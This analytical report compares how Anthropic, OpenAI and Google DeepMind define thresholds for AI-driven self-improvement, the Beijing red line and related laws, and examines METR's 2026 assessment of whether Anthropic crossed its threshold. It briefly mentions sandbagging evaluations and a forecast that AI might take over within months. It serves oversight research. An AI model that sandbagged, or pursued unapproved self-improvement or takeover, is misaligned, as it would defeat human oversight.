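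OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks in May 2026. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had been given a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of full automation. The early sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign is several months of improvements as large as the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, each made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024.

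A fivefold pace is a much higher threshold than a doubled one. Under the same assumptions, it takes 49 times the research labour, compared with 6.25 times for a doubling.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) sets two levels for machine-learning research. The acceleration level applies once people have used a model to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at about the same cost.

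| Threshold | Measure | Number | Baseline | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Whether models could replace the research staff | Up to 5 times the cost | Present staff | The test and its pass mark |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace at which AI abilities improve | 2 times | The pace expected without AI's help, and the fastest pace seen without it | Which index to use; when AI's help became "significant" |
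| OpenAI, High | Help that each researcher gets | One assistant each | 2024 | How to measure the help |
| OpenAI, Critical | Skill of a research agent, or time taken to improve a model | 5 times as fast, for several months | 2024, for the time only | "Superhuman"; how to compare two improvements |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | None | "Historical rates" | "Substantially"; the years; the index |
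| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether a model can do any team's work | About equal cost | Google's own teams | The test; how much supervision people may give |

Anthropic tests how well models could stand in for its researchers, but its policy names no score that would count as substitution. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Under that policy, the company could treat 62.8% or 95% as the passing score. OpenAI's two job titles are similarly unclear. In September it announced that it had built a research "intern", but an outsider couldn't tell from the definition of High how an intern differs from a mid-career engineer's assistance.

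The undefined word that matters most is probably "significant" in Anthropic's baseline. Nobody has fixed the date when AI's contribution to research became significant, and the choice of date can change the threshold by more than a factor of two. In Epoch AI's figures for the best public models, if AI's contribution was not yet significant in the first year of reasoning models, the fastest earlier pace is about 14 points a year, and progress has to reach 28. If it was already significant by then, the baseline is the 6 points a year of the models before them, and progress has to reach only 12. Anthropic's own pace would give different numbers, but the problem is the same.

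### Judges and duties

All three companies judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. The section on governance in its framework is one short paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, calls the section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement.

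*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested it for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), but not for self-improvement. It also points out that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop anything. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, run unconventional security projects, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish risk reports that an outsider reviews. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models against the best-resourced states, but says it can't commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development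 only in particular circumstances. One is when it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

OpenAI's policy is stricter as written. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. But the policy lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

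Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model past either level or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. High-risk use includes automating machine-learning research. The company does not ask for a safety case before developing the model further. It also recommends security levels 3 and 4 for the two levels, on a scale based on work by the think tank RAND, but may decide that lower security is adequate if it matches what rivals have.

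The acceleration level also comes late, because a model can reach it only after progress has sped up. Google DeepMind sets earlier "alert thresholds" to give warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the acceleration level is still distant.

Suppose AI makes a company's progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and 2.5 times as fast as it ever was before AI helped. This would fairly clearly meet Anthropic's threshold. It would not count as OpenAI's late sign of Critical, which requires progress twice as fast. Whether it would meet Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what the company means by "substantially" and which past period it compares against.

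### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic is the best case for studying how a written threshold changes, because it keeps old versions online and lists its reasons for the changes. The first version, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without people, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and reduced the replication threshold to a "checkpoint", because it had decided that the abilities described there did not need stronger safeguards.

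| In force from | What would cross the threshold | Compared with the wording before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating the scaling of AI | New |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels | Clearer, about as hard |
| 24 February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Harder and vaguer |
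| 2 April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling progress compared with no significant help from AI | Clearer, and harder on most readings |
| 8 July 2026 | The same, but progress must also be double the fastest earlier pace | Harder, clearer in part |

#### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 kept the two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic quantified as two years of growth in effective compute in one year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

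Anthropic's March 2025 split of the threshold into two levels looks harmless. Models were far from both levels, so Anthropic had nothing to gain from the split at the time. It also let people discuss a junior researcher's job separately from the speed of the whole field.

Even so, neither level came with a fixed test. In 2024 Anthropic had given up choosing tests in advance, saying that they may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself. Instead it had to argue that each model was far enough from the threshold. This was reasonable given how quickly models reach top scores on tests, but it meant that the evidence for a verdict would depend on judgement just when models came close to the threshold.

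That happened within two years. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

#### The February rewrite

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no entry-level threshold. The only remaining threshold for AI research is the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and the policy omits the 35-fold estimate that quantified the old wording.

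GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier policy as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's main argument for rewriting the policy was that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also thought that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid.

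Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) treats the policy's rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those commitments and argued for the changes, maintains that it was a mistake to make such specific commitments.

The argument about rivals may be right, but it is a reason to lighten the duties, not to remove the lower threshold. Anthropic could have kept the entry-level test and attached a smaller duty to it. In the new policy, Anthropic suggests that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding requirements, and the test it had just deleted fits that description well. Of all its changes, this one looks most like moving the goalposts, because it raised the threshold two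 weeks after the company had said it could barely tell whether its newest model was under the old one.

The practical loss was smaller than it sounds. If a model had passed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. The company had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore still get the analysis, and probably more of it, but they no longer get a yes-or-no answer to the understandable question of whether Claude could do a junior researcher's job.

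#### The April clarification

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April, because readers had found that the February sentence could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the first. It described the change as minor on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

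If doubled productivity had been enough in April, the fourfold gain research staff had estimated in March would probably have put Anthropic past its threshold already, even after a large discount for optimism. The company's reading is still the more natural one, though its timing may look convenient, because "two years of AI progress" describes how much AI improves rather than how much researchers produce.

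The April version also stopped using 2018 to 2024 as the baseline and instead compared present progress with what Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. This fixed a fault, because under the old baseline Anthropic might have counted the jump from reasoning models as self-improvement. But the new baseline can only be estimated, because a company that has used AI every day for two years can't observe how it would be doing without it.

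#### The July threshold

In its July update, Anthropic added the second baseline, the fastest pace observed before AI contributed much. According to its changelog, it did so because people had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic answered that it would not, because whatever was slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, in which case progress would not accelerate. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

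Invented figures, in index points a year, show what the change does. They assume that automated research is plausibly the cause.

| Progress now | Expected without AI's help | Fastest earlier pace | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 10 | Crossed (needs 14) | Not crossed (needs 20) |
| 21 | 9 | 10 | Crossed (needs 18) | Crossed (needs 20) |
| 21 | 12 | 10 | Not crossed (needs 24) | Not crossed (needs 24) |

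The July wording can never be easier to meet than April's, because it keeps April's comparison and adds another. The first row shows the case that Anthropic wanted to exclude. Research has become so hard that progress without AI would have dropped from 10 points a year to 7, but AI has lifted it to 15. It is defensible to leave this case out of a test for runaway progress, but a company in that position gets more than half its progress from AI, and many people would want to know that.

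Anthropic made a less conspicuous change in the same sentence. In April it was enough that a continuing trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", which excluded very little because almost any trend could. Since July the trend has to be one that "seems likely to lead" there. This can be read as a third condition, and a demanding one, since a company may double its pace and then stay at that level indefinitely. When Cotra restated the July threshold in plain words, she listed the doubling and its cause but left this phrase out. Careful readers could therefore accept the same figures and disagree about whether a doubling is enough.

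The timing again invites suspicion, because Anthropic tightened the wording when it was close enough to the threshold for the wording to matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold first among the changes to the policy. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, one week after the new wording took effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's statement that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

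Anthropic had made a similar change in May to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old version applied to AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make them, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web notes that Anthropic says its models may significantly help people who want to make these weapons but don't meet the new threshold.

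However, Anthropic published its reason and the old text, so anyone can apply the April wording to the same evidence. It also did not use the stricter wording to delay a verdict for long. In November it declared the stricter threshold met, based on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

Mowshowitz finds the July wording "harder to parse but fine", but he objects to the habit of rewriting thresholds. He expects that any leading company whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects a company to act if a model is plainly dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch, even if it doesn't quite meet the wording. He does not want thresholds frozen, because a company that can never relax a rule will only write weak ones. But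 he thinks a change should need a much stronger justification when a model is about to cross. That seems right, and February's rewrite would have been harder to justify by that standard than July's, which at least came with an argument about the threshold itself.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines in AI. The first red line rules out any AI that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

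The criterion specifies an event but no measure, date, judge or minimum size of improvement. It gives mixed results when applied to what people were doing with AI by 2026.

| Practice | Human approval | Human assistance | Line crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes training code, and an engineer reads and merges it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude writes training code, and an engineer approves it unread | In form only | Hardly any | Depends on "explicit" |
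| The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself for 80 rounds | For the experiment, not for each change | In setting it up | Depends on whether each change needs both |
| An office agent saves notes that help it do the next task better | Usually a general setting | None | Yes, read literally |

The last row is the most awkward, because agents that update their own notes and instructions are ordinary software, and hardly anyone thinks they cross a red line for humanity. A reader can exclude them by arguing that the signatories meant only improvements to the model, or only large improvements, but the text contains neither restriction.

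The words "able to" cause a different difficulty, because whether an AI can improve itself depends partly on its skill and partly on what people let it access. A company can keep a very skilled model from crossing the red line by restricting its access to its own weights and to chips. Nobody can do that once the weights are free to download, since any user can give the model a copy of itself and enough computing power to retrain it. Read strictly, the red line would forbid publishing the weights of any model that is good enough at AI research to improve itself.

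The rule on assistance matters most at the leading companies. In its June essay, Anthropic said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. As long as staff still choose the problems and correct the work, the company clearly gives both approval and assistance. As they do less, their assistance can shrink to almost nothing even if approval remains explicit, because the statement sets no minimum level of assistance.

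In the earlier example, an engineer's reply, "The second," stopped a training run from counting as full RSI. Under the Beijing statement, the same reply might be the assistance that keeps the company from crossing the red line. The red line and full RSI are nearly the same boundary, and in both cases somebody has to decide how small a contribution still counts. But a company that wants credit for full RSI will play down what its staff did, while one accused of crossing the red line will play it up.

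### Laws and treaties

Lawmakers have described capabilities close to AI self-improvement but haven't defined it. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that may show "adaptiveness" after deployment, which a recital explains as self-learning that lets the system change while in use. That would cover the office agent with its notes but not a model that trains its successor. Another recital lists models "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties of their own, and this one doesn't specify how much of the training a model would have to do. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, defines an AI system in similar terms and doesn't define self-improvement.

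California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act defines catastrophic risk by the harm done, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an AI that made research ten times faster without causing such harm would not count.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks could have given their self-improvement thresholds legal force, but Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with the Californian law in separate compliance documents. OpenAI has also written a separate document for the new laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement,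 though part of self-improvement might come under loss of control.

The closest thing to a legal definition may be in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence partly by a potential capacity to modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly evade human control. This excludes the harmless office agent, which the Beijing statement includes. It would also exclude a model that doubled the pace of AI research every year with its makers' full approval, which is the case Anthropic's threshold was written to cover.

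## The 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. By the end of November it had declared that its threshold for AI research had been met. In between, Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same internal data and described it differently, although they agreed that the models in use in July posed little danger.

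### The February staff survey

Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had supported it.

Besides doubting the survey's size, framing and coarse answers, METR found a counting error. Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people each answer is 5% of the result.

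METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. The lack of such reports is useful evidence, since many people outside Anthropic were using the model and could have noticed.

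METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. This objection became more important later.

METR published one review of the report as received and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It told readers to rely on the original review, which records Anthropic's original argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

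### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered its models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now saw signs of acceleration in automated research. The risk report included Model 2, an exploratory model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap that Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month's progress. Outsiders tracking the company's pace from its released models would have missed this gain.

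The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster than it would be without AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated one of the company's leading indicators itself from the numbers in this version and got 1.97.

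The public statement was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the two numbers differ by only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had reason to be cautious because it suspected that its estimate was too high. It could have published both the estimate and the suspicion, but it said only that it had not yet crossed the threshold, which it privately considered a close call.

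In its 5 November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an "early warning threshold", which a company can cross while its models are still fairly safe.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's pace on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees between 12 August and 29 October and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa notes, neither requested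 nor received access to the models themselves.

In the main analysis, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

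The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and give reason to distrust the 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, which would give reason to distrust the comparison with other companies.

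The unreleased models helped METR judge whether the acceleration had lasted. These newer models continue the faster trend, which makes it harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only public models could argue this.

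METR also considered evidence other than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

#### How much of it was due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain.

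Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

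METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic would also cross its threshold if its models could replace its whole research staff. METR's finding makes it hard to argue that they could, so the dispute was about acceleration.

#### How independent METR was

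One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Both pressures would probably make an evaluator more lenient towards the company, yet METR publicly corrected Anthropic's August claim.

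A more serious limit was Anthropic's control over what METR could examine. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check would have helped outsiders judge how Anthropic was using its extra speed, though it would not have changed the estimate of 1.9.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists what the public could not see, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

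Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. If a laboratory has doubled its pace, its rivals would like to know how, and a company that warns about a race should not tell them. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the most important conclusions. Readers can use the published figures to argue about the index, but they cannot see why METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI or why it found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration.

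Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

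### "Already crossed" or "imminently"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was finishing its work. In its filing for the sale, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra quoted this and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of Anthropic's policy and METR's assessment.

The filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed. Companies list possible risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the phrase "may imminently" commits them to very little. Cotra's reading is more definite, but she had not seen the redacted evidence either.

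Skeptics of the finding could cite METR's own caveats. The range for its estimate starts at 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. Bot Mutiny notes that METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Lorica thought the central finding was significant but warned that it may not apply to more complex work, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

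Forecasters changed their views before anyone had ruled on whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By that estimate, Anthropic was five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

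Others had been further off. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised. Later in November, he reported that Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, now thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause.

Either 1.9 or 2.1 times the old pace would have been far above what Greenblatt expected, so the difference hardly matters for these forecasts, but it could decide whether Anthropic crossed its threshold.

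### The threshold, clause by clause

#### What has to speed up

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI abilities improve, and this part of the wording mostly worked. Anthropic had already clarified in April that researchers' productivity was not the measure, so the staff polls could not settle the dispute.

However, the wording does not specify which abilities count. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was unsure how closely this tracks what models can do in the real world. Someone who thinks the threshold covers all abilities could accept the doubling and still say that the evidence covers only part of what the threshold requires, unless they consider gradable tasks a fair sample. Anthropic could have prevented this disagreement by naming its index in the policy, although the index is also flawed because the company's tests are increasingly saturated.

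#### Twice what

The baseline caused more trouble than any other clause. To cross the threshold under the July wording, Anthropic has to progress twice as fast as it did in its fastest stretch of at least three model generations before AI helped significantly, and twice as fast as it would expect to now without such help.

METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may be slower than Anthropic's fastest earlier pace. If the company's best run of three generations was a third faster than that average, progress at twice the average is only 1.5 times the fastest pace (2 ÷ 1.33). But Anthropic's models were already helping with some of the research by 2025. If that help was significant, part of METR's period should not count as a baseline.

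Summaries of METR's finding use different baselines. Cotra compares the latest year with the twelve months before it. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. Both comparisons imply that progress was about twice as fast in the latest year as in the baseline period, but a few slow or fast months at the start of any of these periods could change that figure.

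The comparison with progress without AI received much less attention, and METR's central figures fall short of the threshold on that measure. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors caused the remaining 0.2, so progress without AI would now run at 1.2. The present pace is about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2), the same figure that Lifland and colleagues give for the effect of AI alone. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates, again assuming that AI caused 80% of the increase.

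| Present pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace expected without AI | Present pace divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, with other developers' models | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9, from the main analysis | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.0, METR's overall judgement | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2.8, the top of the interval | 1.36 | 2.1 |

By this arithmetic, Anthropic's progress would have to be almost 2.7 times as fast as before to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. The result depends on a guess of 80%, and it ignores any help that AI gave during the earlier period. If AI had supplied a tenth of that earlier progress, the 1.7 would become about 1.8. The requirement would also be easier to meet if research had become so much harder that progress without AI would have slowed.

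Cotra's summary of the threshold mentions only the fastest earlier pace, and METR's estimate of about 2 is close enough to support her reading. If both comparisons are used, the published figures fit "may imminently meet" better than "already crossed". METR may have seen stronger evidence, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether it did.

The August statement adds to the confusion because Anthropic's "factor of 2" compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the models' progress with past progress. The two can differ even if both are measured correctly. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and that a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer internal models. Someone who compared these figures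 with the threshold without checking what each measured could easily conclude that Anthropic was past it or well short of it.

#### Whether AI is the cause

Attribution is probably the hardest scientific question in the case, but this clause caused little difficulty because it requires only that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the acceleration. METR's 80% is far above what the clause requires, and 40% would arguably have been enough. Even the researcher who ranked hiring as the leading cause did not rule out AI as a substantial one.

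The wording is lenient enough that people could disagree about AI's exact share and still agree that this condition was met. But the baseline, which is how fast progress would be without AI, also depends on that share, so uncertainty about the share makes the baseline uncertain.

#### Where the trend leads

Since July, the threshold has also required that the acceleration seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines what the doubling implies for each link in the feedback loop, in which better AI adds research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

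Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to research labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the link from labour to total effort. Anthropic has apparently doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which contradicts the strictest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow it down later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so extra researchers might not help much until the company had more chips.

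He also responds to people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If extra research effort did not cause it, he argues, each unit of effort must be producing more progress than people thought, which strengthens another link in the loop. Faster hiring would be an exception, since it adds effort without help from AI, but according to Cotra, Anthropic's workforce was still growing at roughly its old rate.

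Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought, but an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable. The clause requires less than an explosion, and the evidence gives some support to that lesser outcome. Whoever makes the decision has to judge how much support counts as "likely".

#### Who decides, and when

McCandlish, who makes the final decision with the chief executive, told METR in response that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". This was a reasonable description of the evidence, but applying the threshold required a yes-or-no answer. METR could call a crossing plausible and Cotra could say that one seemed to have happened, but neither could officially declare it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so at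 the time, according to The Next Web.

In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner reported. Under the policy, the company can cross the threshold if it "observes or expects" the doubling, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether its past year had been 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast as the baseline. The declaration did not by itself oblige the company to stop developing models.

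Because the threshold depends on what Anthropic expects, the August verdict is harder to defend. A company that has calculated figures close to 2, and sees research accelerating, might well expect to pass 2 soon. Anthropic could answer that it thought its estimate was too high, or that it did not yet expect the pace to last. The policy does not settle this because it does not specify how far ahead the expectation extends. If it extends a year ahead, Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold by July, but if it covers only the models already in use, the public evidence supports little more than METR's assessment of "plausible".

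## Who judges, what follows, and how a criterion may be changed

Anthropic judged in August that it had not crossed its threshold, and in November that it had. It had also written the threshold, changed the wording in July and decided what it would have to do if it crossed the threshold. A criterion can't bind a company that controls all of this, however precise the wording. Someone else needs to see the evidence and rule on it, the ruling needs to have a consequence, and there need to be rules for changing the wording.

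### Who could judge

| Judge | What the judge can see | Who can cut off access | What could bias the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | Nobody | "Crossed" may cost months of work and a lot of revenue |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company | Fear of losing access or future work |
| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Legislators and courts | Lobbying, or a political quarrel with the company |
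| Prediction platform | What anyone can read | Nobody | Little, unless the person who settles the question has also bet on it |
| Agreed panel | What the two sides hand over | Either side | Loyalty to whoever appointed the member |

The company has the most information and also the most to lose. In September, Amodei wrote of Anthropic's own risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

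A company can make its verdict more credible by having an internal audit team that doesn't build models make it. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the auditors can be employees, outside specialists under an internal chief, or an outside firm, and they can work once a year or continuously. Their access to information probably matters more than how often they audit. Policies and organisation charts help them check whether staff followed a procedure, but they need test results, logs and code to judge whether progress has doubled.

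An outside evaluator such as METR has less reason than the company to conclude that a threshold has not been crossed, but the company can end the arrangement or redact the findings. Amodei proposed in November that the law should require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Evaluators would then not have to worry about losing access, but the company might still choose them. There are so few frontier companies that an evaluator who offends one may lose a large part of the market. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest safeguard is a compulsory audit by someone the company did not pick.

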